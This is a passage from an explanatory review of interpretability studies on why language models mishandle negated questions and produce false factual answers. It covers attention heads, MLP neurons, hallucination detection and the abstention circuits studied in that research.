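The information that reaches the last position does not yet specify an answer such as "Paris" either, because adding "not" changed the activations in much the same way for questions with different answers. In layer 22, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Subtracting this common direction from the activations on negated questions brought back the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent without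 the subtraction.

That result varies by model. The same subtraction had a clear effect in Gemma 3 4B, but in Qwen3.5 9B it raised the share of original answers only from 1.1 to 11.6 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B it had no effect at the layer the researchers chose for the comparison, though it had more effect at an earlier layer. A single "negation direction" therefore describes Gemma better than it describes the other two models.

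### Less "Madrid", more "city", and a favorite

Once the signal reaches the last position, three things change in the layers above it.

Some attention heads retrieve less of the original answer when a question is negated. The clearest example in Gemma 3 12B is head 13 in layer 31 (L31H13). On an ordinary question, it attends to the word that identifies the answer, such as "Spain", and its output supports "Madrid". With negation, it attends to that word much less.

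Other heads attend more to the category words. Their output promotes the category as a whole rather than a specific replacement. On a question about color, for example, one of these heads promoted "color", "colour" and "pigment".

The third change is in the MLPs, where certain neurons promote particular members of the category, such as "Paris". Just 1 percent of the neurons in these layers account for about 40 percent of the total push towards the new answer.

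To check that these components matter, the researchers reset them on negated questions to the values they had on the original ones. Resetting five heads produced a shift of 21.4 percent, against 2.1 percent for random heads. Resetting 256 neurons produced a shift of 24.7 percent, against 0.1 percent for random neurons. Resetting both together produced a shift of 35.2 percent, so other components must account for a good part of the effect.

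"Promoting an alternative" is also a slightly misleading name for what the neurons do. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to the "not", the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26, a factor of nearly 4,000 in probability. The log-probability of the alternative fell too, by 1.06. The alternative gained only relative to the original answer, so most of the benefit came from making "Madrid" less likely.

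The model's choice of alternative depends little on which answer the question rules out. Yoon and colleagues searched for the part of the activations that controls which member of a category the model prefers, and separately for the part that controls the category. Adding "not" mostly left the category unchanged but shifted the preference within it toward the model's favorite, in roughly the same direction whatever the original answer was. This explains why a model does worse when its favorite is the answer it should avoid.

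The researchers contrast this with classical accounts of human negation, in which people first think of the un-negated content and then use it to decide what to exclude. (Later work on people suggests that the two stages overlap.) A person who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain can more easily answer the negated question, whereas these models make more errors when they know the answer well.

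### Why confident answers survive

If the model had overlooked the "not" in the failures, L31H13 should behave there as it does on ordinary questions. It does not. On 1,272 factual pairs, its attention to the answer-bearing word changed as follows:

| | Original question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed its answer | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| Model repeated its answer | 38.1% | 17.2% |

The head's attention fell by more than half even when the model went on to repeat "Madrid", but it fell further when the model succeeded. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this difference. For 150 of the questions, the model succeeded with some negation words and failed with others, and the head's attention was still higher in the failures (16.2 percent against 8.5).

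A simple explanation for the effect of confidence is that "not" shifts the gap between two answers by a roughly fixed amount. Suppose the shift is about 6 units of log-probability. If "Madrid" started 4 units ahead, the model now prefers something else. If it started 9 units ahead, it still leads by 3 and the model repeats it. Yoon and colleagues reason similarly, and their retraining method, ALiT, requires a larger correction for more confident answers.

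However, the researchers' own data do not confirm this explanation. If confident answers survive because the model retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval routes should support the original answer more in the failures than in the successes. The researchers measured this support on the ordinary questions by blocking the routes and recording how far the answer's log-probability fell. In Gemma 3 12B it fell by 0.047 in the failures and 0.084 in the successes, a difference well within the margin of error. Results for two other models were equally inconclusive, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was clearly weaker in the failures. Confidence and repetition are linked, but nobody has shown that stronger retrieval causes the link.

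L31H13 also looks more like a symptom of failure than its main cause. The researchers took 606 pairs on which the model had repeated its answer and removed what five heads, including L31H13, contributed from the answer-bearing words. The model still repeated its answer on 94.9 percent of the pairs. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons instead lowered that to 58.6 percent, and doing both lowered it to 57.6 percent. Strengthening the correction can therefore fix many failures, mostly through the MLPs, but more than half remained.

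*Semantic Gravity Wells* found a similar pattern on a different task. It gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told the model not to use that word. The chance of a violation rose with P₀, the probability of the word without the ban, and roughly followed

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The model broke the ban in 5 percent of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44 percent when P₀ was at least 0.8.

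Still, P₀ predicts the average much better than it predicts any single prompt. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 when the model complied and by only 0.19 when it did not. Some of this difference is true by definition, since a failure is a case in which the word remained likely. But the two groups were almost identical without the ban, so confidence alone can't explain the difference. The biggest difference was again in the MLPs. In the last layer, they added 12.4 points to the forbidden word's score in the failures and 9.7 in the successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

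Unlike the Madrid question, a ban on a word has to name the word. In 27 percent of the failures in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the ban made the forbidden word more likely than before, compared with 13 percent of the successes. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models and found that "do not mention X" often made X more probable. A small number of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for most of the increase. However, their comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including X, so the increase may come from naming X rather than from the "not". Either way, this effect cannot explain why models repeat "Madrid", because "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not contain that word.

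### Late shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues used simpler prompts. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair they chose two one-token answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and recorded which one the model scored higher. They tested six models of about seven billion parameters that had only been pretrained.

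The models were nearly perfect on the original prompts. On the negated ones they chose the right answer only about half the time, although they were sensitive to the negation in more than 95 percent of pairs. A model counts as sensitive if

score("dog") − score("frog")

is higher on the negated prompt than on the original one.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because a shift of any size counts. If "frog" leads by 5 points on the original prompt and by 1 point on the negated one, the model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer. But accuracy would not distinguish this model from one that ignores the negation and gives the same wrong answer.

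An accuracy of about half could also mean the models were guessing between the two words. To check this, the researchers tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its pretraining. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. Pure guessing would have kept accuracy near half throughout. The drop suggests the model first learned to favor the positive answer regardless of the prompt, and only later learned to partly offset this.

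To find where the bias acts, Zhou and colleagues stopped the later layers from drawing information from the rest of the prompt. From a chosen layer upwards, they let each position attend only to itself and to the prompt's first token, which carries no useful information.

| Model | Original prompts (%) | Negated prompts (%) | Negated prompts, late attention off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
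| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, with very little loss on the original prompts. Removing part of a model rarely improves its performance. The researchers conclude that some late attention heads are shortcut heads, which promote words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". This is the best direct evidence for the surface-association account of negation errors. The gains are somewhat overstated, because the last column shows the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads cannot be the whole explanation.

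### Construction and suppression

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could promote animals in general and then demote amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a single representation that directly promotes other animals, which they call construction.

They found both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the early layers, attention moves information about the "not" to the word "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt was negated from the activations at that word. Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. In Llama, switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while switching it off around layer 17 improved it.

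The researchers translated the middle layers' attention outputs into vocabulary words to see what those layers pass on. For "not gas" the top words included "solid", for "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". According to annotations by another language model, words related to the negated phrase were among the most promoted in over 80 percent of prompts, while words related to the excluded concept were among the most suppressed in over 30 percent. The researchers infer that constructing a representation of the negated phrase plays a larger part than suppressing the excluded concept.

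The 80 percent figure is probably generous, because the annotator looked at the top ten words from each of nine layers and needed only one match, and many more words relate to "not in Asia" than to "Asia". But the examples are hard to explain by word association alone. "Gas" often occurs with "solid", but also with "liquid" and "pipe", and "inland" is not an obvious associate of "located near the ocean". Evidence from Llama's later MLPs supports the same reading. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and, for 8 of them, found features in these MLPs that promoted suitable answers, such as "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that are not open source.

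### Small models and made-up words

GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, gives a less clear picture. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and scored each pair by how much the negation lowered the probability of a target word:

score = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

They count a positive score as a failure, which is odd because a positive score means the target became less likely, and "Paris" should become less likely after "The capital of France is not". They report a 100 percent failure rate on capitals, with an average score of 2.04. If the target was the true capital, GPT-2 lowered its probability every time, on average by a factor of nearly eight (assuming natural logarithms). This is evidence that GPT-2 is sensitive to negation, but it doesn't show that another word became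 the most likely next word.

The same convention makes their causal results hard to interpret. A few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 accounted for most of the effect. Disabling them on negated sentences raised the score, which the researchers describe as a loss of sensitivity. A higher score would ordinarily mean greater sensitivity, and the researchers suggest that the heads may mainly favor affirmative statements. On a second set of 360 pairs that were more natural, disabling the heads lowered the score, but only from 0.762 to 0.755. The study is decent evidence that middle-layer heads matter for negation in GPT-2, but weak evidence about what they do.

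In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small did little better than chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present. They also tested the larger Gemma-2-27B on sentences with made-up words, for which it could have no stored associations. A small set of features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and the researchers could reverse the model's handling of the logic by changing those features. The claim that models handle negation by surface association may therefore be roughly right only for small, old models.

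### Do the accounts conflict?

Yoon et al. and Zhou et al. largely agree on how negation moves through a model. In both studies, the "not" first affects nearby content words, then reaches the end of the prompt through attention in the middle layers, and the later layers determine whether it changes the answer.

The two studies differ in what the model promotes in place of the original answer. In the amphibian prompts, the promoted words depend on what the prompt excludes. In the capital questions, the model shifts towards the same default answer whatever it should exclude. The difference between the prompts probably explains this. The model can combine "not" with "amphibian" straight away because both words are in the prompt. Since "Madrid" is not in the question, the model would have to retrieve it in order to exclude it, but the mechanism works by weakening that retrieval. "Not an amphibian"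 also suggests alternatives such as mammals and birds, whereas "not Madrid" rules out one city without suggesting another, so the model may fall back on a default. Neither study ran both kinds of prompt, so this explanation is untested.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a separate shortcut that overrides a working negation mechanism, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to weakness in the mechanism itself. These explanations could describe the same thing. A head that still gives 17 percent of its attention to "Spain" on a negated question is an undersized correction in Yoon and colleagues' account and a shortcut in Zhou and colleagues'. Since both groups used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, someone could check whether the heads that do harm on the amphibian prompts are the ones whose attention fails to drop on the capital questions.

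One result suggests the overlap is only partial. Removing what five retrieval heads took from the answer-bearing words corrected about 5 percent of the repeated answers in Gemma 3 12B and 3 percent in Llama. Switching off all attention in the late layers helped far more on the amphibian prompts. The second intervention is much broader, so the comparison isn't fair, but the difference fits with the larger role of MLPs in repeated single-answer facts. The studies also used different models and scoring. One compared two given words in base models, and the other judged full answers from instruction-tuned models.

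### Do models ignore "not"?

The models that researchers have examined do respond to the "not" internally, even though their output often looks as if they ignored it. Attention head L31H13 halves its attention to "Spain" in cases where the model still answers "Madrid", and the scores of "frog" and "dog" move in the right direction in more than 95 percent of pairs.

Translation provides an independent check on whether models can process negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open models, four of which also appear in the first table above, and found that they preserved negation almost perfectly when translating. They averaged the difference in activations between 150 negated sentences and their positive counterparts. Adding this difference while a model translated from English put a negation into the output 87 to 99 percent of the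 time, and subtracting it removed one 77 to 95 percent of the time. Random directions typically did neither. Llama 3.1 8B, which repeated 71 percent of its answers to negated questions, was among these models, so it can evidently represent a "not" and act on it. The difficulty with negated questions seems to lie in holding back a well-known answer and finding another, which translating "Madrid is not the capital" doesn't require.

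This applies best to the simple presence of a negation word. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) used worked examples in the prompt to teach models to identify either the negation cue or its scope. The models formed a reusable internal representation of the cue task, but did so less readily for the scope task.

Some evidence suggests that models differ in how much they attend to negation words. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) reports that within a model family, accuracy on negation tasks correlated more closely with attention to those words than with model size. But in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, attention to "Do not" was the same whether or not the model followed the instruction. These findings can both be true if attention to negation helps explain why one model does better than another but not which prompts a given model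 gets wrong.

All the internal evidence comes from open models, most of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 in the same way. Their rates of repetition look similar, but the cause could be different.

These findings support the weaker version of step 2 in the common-cause argument, in which association outweighs the "not". They give less support to the idea that the model repeats "Madrid" because it skipped a check. Gemma 3 12B does little checking even when it succeeds, since it does not seem to compare its candidate with the answer it should exclude. It retrieves the excluded answer less strongly and favours another. The same process occurs when the model fails, but it is weaker.

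## How false factual answers arise

A model that repeats "Madrid" in answer to a negated question has the right fact but fails to suppress it. False answers to ordinary questions raise two different issues, namely where the false answer came from and why the model gave it instead of abstaining. Surface association may explain where the answer came from, but most of the evidence on why models don't abstain supports other explanations.

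### Sorting false answers by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that false answers have more than one cause. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The prompts didn't ask about cities, so the birthplaces of Obama and Brenda Johnston only illustrate the distinction. The researchers checked each model's most probable answer against Wikidata, a public database of facts.

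For each false answer, they then tested how much it depended on the subject. They ran the prompt again but blocked attention to the words that named the person. If the model had drawn on something it stored about that person, its predictions should change a lot. If it had mostly continued the phrase "The name of the father of" with a likely name, they should change little. The researchers measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original predictions P and the blocked predictions Q:

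JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The sums run over the vocabulary. The result is zero if blocking doesn't change the predictions, and it grows as the two sets of predictions differ more.

The researchers classified a false answer as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
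|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this measure, 16 percent of LLaMA's false answers were associated, and 14 percent of Mistral's.

The proportions depend heavily on how well known the person is. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 94 percent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1 percent were associated hallucinations and 5 percent were correct. For the most popular, 34 percent were unassociated, 14 percent were associated and 52 percent were correct. Associated hallucinations are therefore mostly errors about well-known people, although unassociated ones were still more than twice as common in the most popular group.

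Inside the model, associated hallucinations look much like correct answers. Both depend on the same stages of the factual recall pathway, while unassociated hallucinations depend less on all of these stages. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-position activations for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2, because they contained information specific to each person. The average was also about 0.2 for associated hallucinations but about 0.5 for unassociated ones, which suggests that the activations for unassociated hallucinations mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording.

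### Detection and refusal training

If associated hallucinations and correct answers produce similar activations in the model, detectors that read those activations should separate them poorly. Cheang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each answer a score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector scores false answers lower than correct ones more often than it scores them higher.

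| Detector (LLaMA-3-8B) | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last position's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral gave the same pattern, with scores of 0.46 to 0.63 for associated hallucinations and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones.

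AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all cutoffs, but anyone using the detector has to choose one. At a middling cutoff, a probe on LLaMA's last position caught 87 percent of the unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the correct answers. The equivalent probe for associated hallucinations caught 60 percent of them and wrongly flagged 32 percent of the correct answers. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed did no better on associated hallucinations (AUROC 0.62, against 0.84 for unassociated ones), because the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

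Refusal training had the same problem. The researchers trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its original answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82 percent of those that would have produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28 percent of those that would have produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5 percent of the prompts it could answer correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated hallucination than a correct answer. Training it to refuse associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for that type only to 33 percent.

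### How much of this follows from the labels

The average for correct answers is a convenient but arbitrary threshold. A false answer counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Many correct answers, perhaps about half, must fall below that average, and the same rule would call them "unassociated" if it applied to them. A lower threshold would put more false answers in the associated group and probably make the group easier to detect, since it would contain more answers unlike typical correct ones. Cheang and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds, so the 16 percent is a poor estimate of how common such errors are.

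Some of the similarity to correct answers also follows from the method. Cheang and colleagues selected associated hallucinations for their strong dependence on attention to the subject, so this attention would be expected to look as strong as it does for correct answers. They acknowledge this and offer as independent evidence the tests in which they corrupted the activations at the subject or the last position. The subject test is not fully independent, however, because the information the model has gathered about the subject reaches the end of the prompt through attention. Corrupting that information at the subject and blocking attention to the subject therefore interfere with the same route.

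The divergence measure is probably also higher for confident answers. If a model spreads its probability over hundreds of first names, blocking the subject may leave it spread over many of the same names. If the model puts 90 percent on one name, blocking the subject can remove nearly all of that. A rule that selects large changes will therefore tend to select confident false answers, which are hard to distinguish from correct ones by their probability.

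The popularity trend is harder to dismiss because the labels did not depend on page views. Refusal training is also a more practical test than comparing activations, though it used the same labels. The division into two kinds looks real, but it is probably less sharp than the detection scores suggest.

A false answer can depend on the subject without coming from words that occur together in the training text. If a website named the wrong father for a politician and the model learned that statement, its answer would depend on the politician's name but would be accurate recall of a false claim. A name can also affect the answer when the model has stored no facts about the person. For example, a Japanese surname makes a Japanese first name more likely for the father.

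Some evidence suggests that the overlap between true and false answers also varies by model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes on activations with classifiers that saw only features of the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct 21 to 25 percentage points better than the best classifier on two standard question sets. It kept about 81 percent of that advantage when moved between datasets, whereas the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B mostly failed to transfer. The Llama probe may have worked better because Meta had trained its Llama 3 chat models to refuse questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly. Cheang and colleagues used a LLaMA model without that training. However, Kazei did not separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, so the probe may have succeeded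 mainly on the kind that is easier to detect.

### Where the false answer comes from

Of the accounts of false answers, Sun and colleagues' theory of word sequences relies most on association. One of their prompts describes a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Olmo-7B completed the name as Elton John, who is English, although Elvis Crespo fits the description. On their account, "successful singer" and "El" together were linked more strongly to Elton John than the whole description was to Crespo.

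Sun and colleagues look for the words responsible for a false answer by generating many new texts that keep random parts of the original prompt, then recording how often the same answer appears when a given sequence of words is present. This shows whether the sequence triggers the answer in other contexts, which removing one word from one prompt cannot. In Olmo's training text, which is public, the sequences identified for that model also tended to occur with the false answers. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute these answers to non-factual associations that are more frequent than the correct ones.

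That explanation fits the examples of Elton John and of Obama and Chicago. It works less well when the model has no strong association with either the right answer or the wrong one. Sun and colleagues attribute such cases to randomness in picking the next word, but Cheang and colleagues always took the most probable answer and still found thousands of such hallucinations. Something about the prompt must have made one name slightly more probable than the others.

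An "unassociated" answer probably comes from the wording of the question. It depends little on the subject, but it may still depend on the relation. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston can use "was born in the city of" to narrow the answer to cities, and then choose a common one.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest why some relations lead to such answers more than others. For certain relations, a single simple formula turns the activations for a subject into a good approximation of the activations for its answer:

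ô = W s + b

In the formula ô = Ws + b, s is the list of numbers that represents the subject, and ô is the predicted list for the answer. W and b are fixed for each relation, such as "is in the country of". Because b is the same for every subject, the formula can produce a list close to those for countries even if s carries no information about the place. If no such formula fits a relation, the model would have less to base an answer on, so it might be more likely to refuse.

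To measure this, Lu and colleagues fitted the formula on three quarters of the real subject–answer pairs for each relation and tested it on the rest:

linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

where o is the list for the true answer. The score rises the more the formula improves on leaving the subject's numbers unchanged.

The SyntHal test contains 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations, so the right response is always to refuse. Asked which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to (linearity 0.92), a model answered "Scorpius". Asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems (linearity 0.62), a model invented "Golan Vekstein". Models tended to hallucinate more often on the more linear relations. The correlation between linearity and hallucination rate was between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models of seven to eight billion parameters, 0.90 in a Mistral model of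 24 billion, and 0.58 in a Mistral model of 123 billion.

Each of these correlations rests on 15 relations, which also differ in other ways, such as how easy it is to name a plausible answer. There are only 88 constellations, whereas a chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped to predict hallucination after they allowed for simple measures of how concentrated the answers were, but they could not fully separate the two effects. They also say they have no direct evidence of cause, which would require changing the linear structure inside a model and seeing whether the model refuses more often.

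The same structure seems to help models answer questions about real subjects. When they did not refuse, they were more accurate on the more linear relations. Their wrong answers on these relations were also more often of the right type, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. If Lu and colleagues are right, a mechanism that helps models retrieve facts also makes it easier for them to produce false answers.

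### Known and unknown names

A model that comes up with a plausible candidate can still avoid a false answer if it recognizes that it knows nothing about the subject and abstains. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that Gemma 2 models of two and nine billion parameters carry an internal signal of whether they know the subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept.

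The researchers prompted the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. Across all four categories, some features activated almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature in the smaller model activated on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown subjects were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

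These features affect whether the model abstains. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma made the chat model refuse nearly every time. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The researchers had to add about twice the normal size of the activations to get these effects, which were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

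Part of the effect occurs through the factual recall pathway. The unknown-entity feature reduces later heads' attention to the name, much as "not" reduces attention to "Spain", so the model retrieves less information about the subject. Gemma had these features before chat training, and refusal training appears to have repurposed them.

According to Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and features that respond to known entities switch this default off. The researchers suggest that the model can hallucinate when a name it recognizes activates these features but it lacks the relevant fact.

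A check on whether the model knows the name explains fabrication well, but it would not catch an associated hallucination. Obama is a known entity, so the check would encourage an answer whether the model was about to say "Honolulu" or "Chicago". Refusal training by Cheang and colleagues led to many refusals for unassociated hallucinations and equally few for associated hallucinations and correct answers, as one would expect from such a check. None of these studies tested whether the training had strengthened an unknown-entity feature.

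### When the signal to abstain is too weak

Even when a model carries information that a question is unanswerable, it may answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision at the moment before the first word of the response. They compared the model's scores for two tokens:

Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_abstain(x)

Here z_answer is the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer, and z_abstain is the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive Δ means the model leans toward answering. The sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

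The researchers tested ten models with three to fourteen billion parameters. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a document that the researchers had removed. Δ was lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. The scores therefore contained information about whether a question could be answered. But Δ was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, where the shift was too small to prevent an answer.

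To find which components promote answering and which promote abstention, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. They classed a component as promoting an answer if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together, the two groups made up 2 to 12 percent of components, depending on the model. The answer-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers than the abstention-promoting ones, so the researchers describe abstention as a late correction that often fails to overcome the support for answering.

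Their results suggest that the late correction is poorly aimed as well as weak, because it often pushes the models toward abstaining on answerable questions. Before any intervention, the models answered about 30 percent of the unanswerable questions but also abstained on 32 percent of the answerable ones. If the correction were only too weak, false abstentions should be rare. Making the abstention components two or three times stronger reduced false answers from about 30 to 20 percent but raised false abstentions from 32 to 42 percent.

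However, removing the "answer-promoting" components changed 32 percent of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3 percent from answering to abstaining. The researchers conclude that these components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions rather than simply promote answers.

Their practical result does not depend on the labels. A small classifier that read the contributions of these components separately made the right decision 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the sign of Δ, and false abstentions fell to 13 percent. The models therefore contain information about answerability that they do not use well. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, so the same circuit may or may not explain a fabricated response to "Who was Brenda Johnston's father?", which has an answer that the model lacks.

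Kazei's tests are a reason to be cautious about that extension. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, refused 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 concerned events after its training data ended. It refused none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Cues such as a recent date in the question seem to have triggered its refusals, rather than a general ability to detect missing knowledge. When Kazei pushed the activations toward refusal, the model always began its response like a refusal, but about two thirds of the time it then gave an answer.

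### Statistical limits and the reward for guessing

The explanations so far concern causes inside particular models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that any model trained to match the distribution of its training text will make certain errors, even if every sentence in that text is true. Their argument appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

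Their proof compares producing a statement with judging one. Suppose someone uses the probabilities of a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid, on a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from a weak form of calibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

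A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). If a model gives all dates the same probability, the classifier rejects every statement, including the true half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. If δ is zero, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. Guessing birthdays at random gives almost exactly the same error rate, so the bound is very tight in this extreme case.

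A model sees some birthdays many times in training and others never. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear so often that this minimum is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

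The bound depends little on surface association. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that its analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or the architecture of current models.

In this theory, errors can come from poorly represented facts as well as missing ones. In all ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although it contains one. The question includes the word's spelling, but a model that reads tokens instead of letters represents that spelling poorly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may also be why models invent academic references, since most publications appear in the training text more than once.

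These results apply to pretrained models. A chatbot can avoid giving a false answer by abstaining, which is why OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. The remaining question is why later training has not taught models to abstain reliably.

Kalai and colleagues again blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and an error lost L points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

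A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows what accuracy alone conceals:

| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt said that there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5 percent of questions and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini, so it had been able to guess before but had abstained instead.

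The researchers also told four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. This is good evidence that models adjust their guessing to instructions but remain overconfident. It is weaker evidence that benchmark scores caused the overconfidence, because the experiment changed the prompts and not the training. A direct test would train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

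### Which accounts are associative

The accounts differ in which part of the error they explain and in how far they rely on association.

| Account | What it explains | Associative? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequence associations | Why the model prefers one false answer to the true one | Yes |
| Associated hallucinations | Why some false answers resemble correct recall | Largely, but some may be accurate recall of false statements |
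| Relational linearity | Why an unknown subject still gets a plausible answer | Partly: the link is between a relation and a type of answer |
| Known- and unknown-entity features | Whether the model treats the subject as familiar | No |
| Commit-abstain circuit | Why the model answers an unanswerable question | No |
| Facts that appear once | Why pretrained models make errors at all | No |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Why later training leaves models willing to guess | No |

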